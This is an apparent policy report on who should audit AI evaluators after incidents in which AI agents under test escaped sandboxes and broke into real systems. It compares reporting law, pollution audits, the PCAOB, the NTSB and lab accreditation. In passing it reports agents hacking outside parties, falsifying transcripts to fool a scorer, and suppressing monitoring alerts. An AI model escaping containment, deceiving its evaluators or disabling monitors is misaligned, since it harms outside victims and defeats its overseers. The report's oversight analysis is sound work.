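Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice it is challenging, so the groups have a plausible argument that they can sue.

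### The Commission and the research exemption

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the European Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models on 2 August.

By early October the European Commission had sent binding requests for information to both companies. More than 30 firms received requests, some of which concerned copyright, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked about security, monitoring and the use of outside experts to test models. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna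 Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it did so because the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

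Any proceedings will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that it covers exactly what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example.

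That reply makes practical sense but has weak support in the Act's text. The exemption depends on the activity and its timing, and it doesn't lapse when something goes wrong. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as planned testing outside a laboratory or simulation, which hardly describes an escape.

Bloomberg's sources argued more convincingly that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. This duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI could answer that it never became the provider of a prototype it didn't intend to sell, but that defence wouldn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol.

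### Which incidents had to be reported

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, if someone is killed or injured
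- loss of control of a model, if someone is killed or injured
- actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

None of the 2026 cases meets the thresholds for injury or catastrophic harm. The law's exclusion for evaluations seems too narrow to cover the kind OpenAI was running, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes it. The exclusion belongs to the deception category and covers evaluations designed to draw out deception, while ExploitGym measures hacking ability. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts, so the company arguably had to report the attack by 4 August, 15 days after it made the connection. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated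 scorer, not the company's monitors. That argument would be harder to make about a discovery OpenAI reported in early October, mentioned by the Associated Press, that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts.

New York's RAISE Act has definitions similar to those in California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it applied to none of these cases.

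The EU's wider rules require providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. These include serious harm to property and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection. Opus 4.7's bulk download of user data may fit that definition better than the attack on Hugging Face, where agents saw very little customer content. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

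| Case | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Probably no duty; arguable under the deception category | By 25 July, if the Act covers the test |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | No duty | By 29 July for the three incidents found in July, on the same condition |
| Irregular itself | No duty, since it isn't a developer | No duty, since it isn't a provider |
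| AISI | No duty, since it isn't a developer | No duty for AISI; probably none for the developers, since nobody has found serious harm |

OpenAI seems to have met the European deadline, because it had told the Commission by the time it went public on 21 July. Anthropic told the Commission before its announcement on 30 July, and may have met the deadline or missed it by a day. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so only the Act's vaguer "without undue delay" standard would apply to its case. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its incident, although these rules didn't require it to.

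All these deadlines start when the developer finds out about the incident, so a developer that monitors its tests poorly may report late, or never, without missing one. Anthropic took months to discover some of its incidents at Irregular.

None of these rules requires anyone to tell the outside victim. Data-breach laws generally place the duty to notify on the organisation that lost the data, which can't warn its customers if it hasn't noticed the break-in. The developer that knows about the break-in has no equivalent duty, though a court might find one in negligence law, since someone who creates a danger generally has to take reasonable care to limit it. Anthropic contacted the organisations it could reach within three days of finding the July incidents, but took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip.

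## What do other industries show about checking the checkers?

Liability rules mostly deal with harm that has already happened, and reporting rules depend on the developer noticing it. Some older industries also check the people who do the testing. The best experimental evidence on whether this works comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of polluting factories.

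### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to hire a private firm to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator each year. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements at all.

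Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions in a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were among the closest to the colleges' readings. The other 240 plants carried on as before.

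Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% were over the limit in the repeat measurements. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from picking better auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to the usual spread of readings, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most.

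The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so it's unclear who would pay for it permanently. The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of them in the year before the trial. Honest reports on AI evaluators might have less effect if nobody could act on them.

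The conflict of interest carries over to AI evaluation, because a firm like Irregular also works for the companies whose models it tests. Gujarat's experience suggests that certifying and rotating auditors doesn't remove the conflict if nobody repeats the measurements.

Measuring an agent's abilities is much less settled than measuring smoke, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's results depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree. Repeat checks should work better for containment, because whether a sandbox's network lets traffic out is a yes-or-no question that a second team could test unannounced.

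Surprise matters in Gujarat because plant operators know when their auditor is coming and can run their pollution controls that day. AI models that detect signs of a test create a similar problem, and testing them by surprise is harder.

### Why accountants stopped reviewing each other

American accountants used to check one another. From 1977, firms that audited listed companies belonged to a scheme in which other accountants reviewed their quality controls, once every three years for the large firms. In December 2001 the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy after admitting that it had overstated its profits. The following month its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest review. Deloitte, a competitor, had looked at 240 of Andersen's audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles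 Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*.

The problem may have gone well beyond Andersen. CFO magazine, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, described a draft government report in which the big accounting firms often found major flaws in each other's audits but publicly gave each other high marks. That account is third-hand, but later research is consistent with it. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* reports no evidence that peer review opinions distinguished good auditors from bad ones, although the reports of the PCAOB, which replaced peer review, did.

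That body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Public Oversight Board (2002), which had supervised peer review for the profession, dissolved itself on 1 May 2002. Congress created the PCAOB that July in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. It is a nonprofit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Exactly two of its five board members must be current or former certified accountants, and none may take money from an audit firm except a fixed pension. Most of its budget, $362.1 million for 2026, comes from fees that listed companies and brokers must pay, according to the SEC (2026). An audit firm therefore can't choose its inspector or threaten to stop paying it.

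The law on *Inspections of registered public accounting firms* requires yearly inspections of firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspections at least every three years for smaller firms. The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it examines based on risk, and some at random. It also tests each firm's quality controls, but must keep its criticisms of them private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix the problems quickly, though investors may never learn that they existed.

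The most watched figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
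| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

A deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits behind the 2025 figures led to a restatement, according to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry. The rates also don't describe audits in general, because inspectors look for risky ones.

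### Does the PCAOB work, and is it still strict?

Research on the PCAOB's early years is fairly encouraging. If investors trust a company's accounts more, its share price should react more strongly to surprises in its profits. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used this idea to study the start of PCAOB inspections, which reached different audit firms at different times. They found that the reaction to a given surprise grew by almost 20% after inspections began. They took care to separate the effect of inspections from that of the other reforms that followed Enron, but they did not weigh the benefit against the cost.

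Some foreign governments have barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, which provides another comparison. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that foreign auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began. Auditors also seem to respond to criticism. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of clients' internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on such controls, according to Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*

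The latest figures are harder to interpret. The combined rate for the four biggest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a year, after the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that a fall this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. It suggests, as speculation, that the PCAOB or the SEC removed findings at the firms' request. Part of its evidence is that the four reports are dated over a span of nine weeks, while the previous year's all had the same date.

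There are innocent explanations too. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and all six firms had been improving since 2023. But a worldwide survey found slightly more problem audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. In June 2026, the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, as reported in Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

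When reported failure rates fall, an outsider can't tell whether audits have improved or the inspector has become more lenient, because the drafts and the firms' objections are confidential. An inspector of AI evaluators would face the same doubt if the failure rates it reported suddenly fell. It could reduce the doubt by publishing what it removed from its drafts, or by having a second body repeat some inspections, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

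The PCAOB's funding and its right to choose which files to inspect would carry over to AI quite easily, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors". But Congress created the PCAOB to inspect a profession that already had licences, accounting rules and a legal requirement that listed companies get an audit, so it was able to begin limited inspections of the biggest firms within a year.

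### How air crash investigators get their evidence

METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI was closer to an accident investigation than an audit. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1974 because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator was at fault.

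Airlines must report an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes over. NTSB staff can enter property, copy records and issue subpoenas. Regulators also require airliners to carry flight recorders, so much of the best evidence exists before anyone has a reason to hide it. OpenAI, by contrast, set the dates and selected the transcripts.

Under the NTSB's party system, the manufacturer, the airline and the unions take part in an investigation by lending technical staff who know the aircraft. The regulator also joins, but lawyers and insurers can't serve as party representatives. The parties help collect facts and may propose conclusions, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the probable cause.

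The system has a conflict of interest, since Boeing's engineers help investigate Boeing's aircraft. The NTSB can manage this partly because it doesn't depend on a party's goodwill. In January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. That June, the NTSB said Boeing had shared unreleased information about the case with journalists. The NTSB then cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's information and said it would subpoena any further records it needed. METR has no comparable way to discipline a developer and still get the evidence it needs.

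Even with a subpoena, investigators can't obtain records that don't exist. Boeing, for example, had no record of the factory work that left the panel without its bolts. Investigators also couldn't get an agent's reasoning if the evaluator hadn't kept it.

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones. It can't fine anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, though the facts it gathers can still be used in court. Keeping the reports out is meant to help engineers speak more freely about their employer. The NTSB's recommendations aren't binding, but the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those it receives.

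An inquiry that does not assign legal blame can still examine managers. In the Boeing case, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the company's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Nguyen and colleagues worry that studying how an AI model behaved lets executives escape responsibility, and the Boeing case partly answers that concern. An investigation can cover both the model and the executives if the investigator sets its scope.

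One major difference is that people notice plane crashes, while several of the break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months. During that time, even an investigator with all the NTSB's powers would not have known to investigate them.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US has tried a similar body for computer security, with a much weaker legal basis. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it the following February. Its members were federal officials and private experts, some of them employed by technology companies. It had no subpoena power, and Congress never passed the department's proposed law to grant it that power.

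The board still produced useful work. In April 2024 it published a review of how hackers linked to China got into US officials' email through Microsoft. The review concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft cooperated, and it corrected its inaccurate public explanation of the intrusion after repeated questions from the board. Voluntary cooperation can therefore produce an unflattering report, at least when the company sells a lot of software to the government requesting its cooperation.

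But the board could not stop the government from disbanding it. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this one, which was then reviewing Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. A law like the NTSB's would have made the dismissals harder, though not impossible. President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman a few months later, but the NTSB kept operating.

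### Who assesses the laboratories' assessors

Laboratories that test drinking water, car parts or DNA commonly work to an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. To become accredited, a laboratory has to satisfy assessors from an accreditation body, who watch staff carry out tests, check that the instruments are calibrated, and ask for evidence that each method works and of how large its errors are. Accreditation covers specific tests, so a laboratory accredited to test water for lead may not be accredited to test it for bacteria.

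Laboratories also take proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results with each other or with a known answer.

The accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and no higher authority checks them, so they assess one another. Every few years, a team from other bodies, usually foreign ones, visits each body and watches its assessors at work. Bodies that pass can join an international arrangement, dating from 2000, whose members recognise each other's accreditations.

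Peer review also produced Andersen's clean report, so it can't be the whole reason accreditation works. Accreditation bodies are less likely to be direct competitors than audit firms like Deloitte and Andersen, and in the EU each country has only one, which is not allowed to compete with the others. But they depend on each other's recognition, which gives them some reason to be lenient. Proficiency tests probably do more to keep the system reliable, because a friendly assessor can overlook sloppy paperwork but can't make a wrong lead measurement correct.

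Even so, accredited laboratories can fail badly. Washington DC's forensic laboratory lost its accreditation in 2021, after experts hired by prosecutors re-examined the cartridge cases from two killings and disputed the laboratory's conclusion that one gun had fired them. An assessor on a routine visit might not re-examine evidence in this way.

In AI, accreditation would be most realistic for narrow tasks, such as running a hacking test offline. An organiser could plant a fault in a sandbox, send copies to several evaluators, and see which of them found the fault before they started a run. The organiser would know the right answer, but capability tests have no answer known in advance. When government institutes test the same model together, as in the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, they learn whether they agree, but they could all be wrong.

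### Standards, people and speed

The Gujarat auditors had a legal limit for each pollutant, and accountants have detailed rules. AI evaluators have nothing as settled. The precautions Anthropic sent its evaluators in August are specific enough to check, but a developer wrote them, and they protect outsiders only as far as it thought necessary.

AI also has very few organisations to do the checking. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms were working at the plants, enough to assign them at random. METR alone is an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, an assessor at OpenAI, an investigator of both companies' incidents and the intended reviewer of AISI's. Random assignment among so few organisations would often give a developer an evaluator it already works with. The small number would also make peer review awkward, because a reviewer might need help on its next investigation from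 the organisation it had just reviewed.

Accounting shows that a shortage of audit firms can last. Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value, so a regulator would hesitate to close one of them.

The most obvious mismatch with AI is speed. The PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections in August 2026, and accreditation bodies can go years between peer visits. Evaluators were testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2. A yearly inspection would often describe a model that its developer had already replaced.

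But the PCAOB and the accreditation bodies inspect the checker. An evaluator's staff, network settings and logging habits probably change more slowly than the models it tests. The open connection at Irregular went unnoticed for about six months. An inspector who visited once in that time and tried to reach the internet from the test machines could well have found it.

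## Who should audit the evaluators?

Whoever audits evaluators has several things to check, and an evaluator may do well on some and badly on others. An auditor can find out whether a sandbox is closed by trying to reach the network from inside it, but a test run in a closed sandbox can still produce a worthless score. An evaluator can also leak a developer's secrets, or soften a report to stay on good terms with the company that gave it access.

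| What to judge | Question | A practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Can an agent under test reach people or systems outside the test? | Try every route out of the sandbox, unannounced |
| Competence | Can staff build a task that works and recognise one that doesn't? | Plant faults in a sample task and see whether they find them |
| Accuracy | Would a second team get a similar result? | Have another team rescore the transcripts and repeat some runs |
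| Confidentiality | Could an attacker or a rival developer get the material? | Audit the security of the evaluator's own systems |
| Independence in money | Who pays, in cash or in kind? | Publish all funding, including free use of models |
| Independence in access | Can the developer end the work if it dislikes the findings? | Read the contract |
| Independence in staff | Do staff own shares in the developer, or plan to work there? | Require declarations of interest and a waiting period between jobs |
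| Independence in publication | Who can delay or block a report? | Compare the drafts with the published text |

Containment is probably the easiest of these to check, and accuracy is much harder. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. An auditor couldn't have told METR which of its three time estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was right, but could have confirmed that METR explained how the result depended on its treatment of cheating.

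Improving evaluators by one criterion can make them worse by another. Many of the people who know these models best have worked for the companies that train them, so a long waiting period between jobs would make evaluators more independent but perhaps less competent. Strict confidentiality gives the developer a reason to read every report before publication.

Independence doesn't guarantee good containment either. AISI doesn't need developers' money, but its agents still reached strangers. METR, which depends on developers for access, says its initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is encouraging, but an organization checking its own records can miss incidents, as Anthropic did in its first search. METR has promised a fuller account.

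### Three developers, one supplier

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had models break into real systems from environments that Irregular built. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor", and treats Anthropic's four cases as a problem in the evaluation supply chain instead of four model failures. That view is at least half right. Anthropic's later investigation found faults in the models too, but the models wouldn't have reached real systems if Irregular's network had been closed.

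When several developers use the same test supplier, one mistake can affect all their tests. Each developer normally sees only its own transcripts, so only the supplier can notice that different companies' models are attacking the same website. A badly designed scenario could also distort every customer's results in the same direction, and the matching scores would seem to confirm each other.

Buyers have few ways to find alternative evaluators. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, reports in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the field relies on reputation and personal networks, so a large company looking for an evaluator contacts one of a few well-known ones.

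Concentration does have one advantage for an auditor, since a single inspection of Irregular would have covered tests for at least three developers. But if Irregular had failed the inspection, suspending it could have left all three short of hacking tests just before they released new models.

### METR's free models

METR refuses payment from developers for its assessments but accepts free use of their models. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research shared free credits worth roughly $400,000.

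There is a good argument for treating credits differently from cash. METR can't pay salaries with them, and without them it would have to spend its donors' money on model use from the company under investigation. The credits are also worth less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments METR announced in August.

The developer's control over access matters more than the money. METR could buy access to a released model at the public price, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model or its raw chain of thought.

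A contract could reduce METR's dependence on developers by fixing the amount of model use before the work starts, so that a developer couldn't reduce it after reading an unwelcome draft. A pooled fund could pay for the computing, as the Gujarat researchers paid auditors from a central pool. METR could also publish the value of the free model use it receives from each company every year. Even with these measures, a developer could still choose not to invite METR back.

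### Developers set the rules

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to tell its evaluators how to contain its models, and Anthropic has already tried this. A developer can refuse to supply a model, which gives it more power over an evaluator than any outside body has today. It also knows before anyone else how capable its next model will be. Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic issued its new precautions about a month after disclosing its first incidents.

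The main objection is that the developer missed the problem last time. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all", in the security work it began in April. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A developer also wants quick results, while other people suffer much of the harm if the sandbox fails.

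Developers might also misuse the power to set conditions for their own examiners. They could use the conditions to exclude an examiner they dislike and cite safety as the reason. A defender of this approach can reply that the conditions should cover only containment, apply equally to everyone and be public. Anthropic's precautions largely meet these criteria, but they would be more convincing if someone other than Anthropic checked whether evaluators and Anthropic follow them.

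### Evaluators review each other

AISI chose peer review when it asked METR to examine its July incident. Other evaluators understand agents, transcripts and sandboxes, and they can start without waiting for Congress or Parliament. METR has publicly criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports while depending on Anthropic for access, which is some reason to expect it to be frank with AISI.

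But peers may share the same habits. AISI says that evaluations of leading models commonly allowed open internet access with cyber safeguards off, so a reviewer from the same field might have thought AISI's settings in June were normal. METR also receives money from AISI. The accountants' experience before Enron shows that reviews between colleagues can become too polite.

Adding reviewers from outside the field would help with the shared habits. A company that tests the security of corporate networks would probably ask why a hacking agent needed the open internet. METR and AISI could also publish the terms of the review and the size of AISI's grant, so that readers can judge the conflict of interest.

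METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents could also serve as an indirect review of Irregular, but METR's access may be too one-sided. According to Anthropic, the agreement covers transcripts and interviews with Anthropic's employees. It doesn't mention Irregular's staff, network settings or work for other customers. METR may therefore learn much less about why the connection was open than about why Claude attacked.

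### A professional body accredits them

Fathom, like Brundage and colleagues, wants something more permanent. In interviews that Fathom published, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, said he would build accreditation first, because clients can't tell which firms can do the work. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argued that an evaluator can't vouch for its own independence when its clients pay it, so there has to be an accreditor above both evaluator and client. Both men's firms would probably benefit from a recognised profession, but their description of the market fits what happened at Irregular.

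Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates, with endorsements for specialities. They would make auditors disclose financial relationships, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods on people moving between the industry and its auditors. They would have a nonprofit like the PCAOB oversee the auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

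Critics can fairly object that it is unclear what the certificate would certify. Brown himself told Fathom that there are "no hard standards" for sufficient testing, and he considers agents the hardest systems to test. An accreditor that started now might only check paperwork or adopt the largest firms' current practices.

Under the proposal for separate endorsements, an accreditor could start with narrow tasks such as offline hacking tests. The certificate would have to state its scope clearly, because a buyer might otherwise take a containment endorsement as proof that the firm's results are accurate.

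### The government licenses them

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main US bill on the subject, would make the largest developers hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". This verifier would audit the developer, assessing whether its safety framework, governance and monitoring were adequate to control catastrophic risk, including risk from models used only inside the company. The duty would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

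A new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue the licences. Applicants would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, report their funding and submit a plan of their methods. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate changes before officials saw it.

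The rules for revoking a verifier's licence are unusually strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if a model the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But each developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors under the old system.

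Licensed verifiers would also get broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and victims would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Supporters of such immunity think open-ended liability keeps competent firms out of the field. The drawback is that a careless verifier would face penalties only from the regulator.

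The licensing provisions in the leading proposal to license AI auditors do not appear to cover a firm that builds test environments for a developer. Irregular, the evaluator whose mistake affected three companies, would therefore probably not be licensed. The provisions would apply to it only if it became a verifier or worked as a verifier's subcontractor, and its business with developers might prevent it from proving its independence.

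Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has suggested that existing powers over technology companies are adequate, so it is doubtful that he would sign the bill.

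Even if the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, the first assessments might not have started until 2028. The licensing rules would have been due in January 2027, and developers would then have had up to a year after the first licence to hire a verifier.

### Anthropic's alternative

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce instead of obtaining a licence, according to Reuters' account of the Politico story (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

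| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for auditors | A licence, after officials approve their independence and methods | Registration |
| Payment | Developer hires the auditor; officials write the rules on conflicts of interest | Developer may pay, if the amount doesn't depend on the result |
| Auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours | Must tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours |
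| Who can stop the model | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to review in court | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| State laws on auditing developers | Blocks new obligations | Blocks some; Anthropic is rewriting this part |

Safety advocates objected strongly. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, one of the many co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the draft "astonishingly bad" in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Under the draft, no other part of the federal government could suspend one.

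Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives officials almost no power to write rules and less power to stop a model in an emergency. He noted that a president hostile to a particular company could abuse both powers. He also thought the draft was better than the Act on some points, since auditors would be employed continuously and have better access to information.

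Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned proposals the company had already made public into bill text and didn't include everything it wanted in law. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise the part on state laws to make clearer that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators. Mowshowitz considered this an improvement but still unacceptable.

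The lack of rulemaking seems to be the draft's biggest weakness when it comes to judging auditors. Registration identifies an auditor, but somebody still has to decide whether that auditor is competent and independent. Bullock's worry about abuse also applies to licences, because a government could threaten to revoke one after an unwelcome finding. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by listing the grounds for revocation and providing for expert panels to advise on them.

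Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act. On the day the bill was introduced, Fathom praised it for combining competing verifiers with revocable licences, but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom evidently sees licensing and professional standards as compatible.

Other politicians want the government to do the testing itself. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Senate talks about letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. In the House, Josh Gottheimer has pressed for mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Either plan would make the auditor less dependent on developers, but it would also make the government an evaluator, and AISI's experience shows that a state evaluator needs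 checking too.

### Parliaments and public auditors check state institutes

A US licence would not bind AISI, and a private accreditor might hesitate to suspend a government body. Democracies already have institutions that check public bodies. The UK's National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, has a legal right to see the papers of government departments, including the one that contains AISI. In the US, the Government Accountability Office could examine CAISI in a similar way.

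This idea seems to have no prominent advocate in the debate over AI evaluators, but it has advantages. AISI couldn't choose its auditor, limit the review to a few days or refuse to invite the auditor back. Parliamentary committees could question ministers about the findings in public.

Public auditors are usually generalists, and they often arrive after something has gone wrong. The National Audit Office can't question the merits of a government's policy objectives. But AISI's decision to leave internet access on was a choice of method, so the office could probably examine it. The office can hire specialists, and it has investigated government computer security before. It wouldn't need much technical skill to ask when AISI had last reconsidered a risky practice and who had approved it.

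Britain may soon be able to add such a check. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out legislation. A law that gave AISI the power to demand models could also require it to account for how it tests them.

### Would any of these have worked?

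The failures at Irregular and AISI make a useful test because they were so different. Irregular needed someone to discover that a supposedly closed connection was open. The earliest known break-in happened in January, so the fault existed for about three months before the April incident. AISI knew its network was open, but needed a reason to change its policy before 25 July. Every result in this table is an inference, because nobody had tried these arrangements in time.

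| Who audits | Finds Irregular's open connection before April? | Makes AISI revisit its policy before 25 July? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Yes, if they had required a network test before each evaluation and seen the result. Anthropic did neither reliably. | Unlikely. By AISI's account, open networks were common practice, and developers had agreed to tests without safeguards. |
| Other evaluators | Perhaps, if the reviewers had tried the connection themselves. A review of documents would have repeated the mistake. | Perhaps. A reviewer might have questioned the policy, or shared AISI's assumptions. |
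| Professional accreditor | Probably, if accreditation had required a network test before each run. A yearly visit alone would probably have come too late. | Unlikely, unless the standard had required a fresh decision for each more capable model. |
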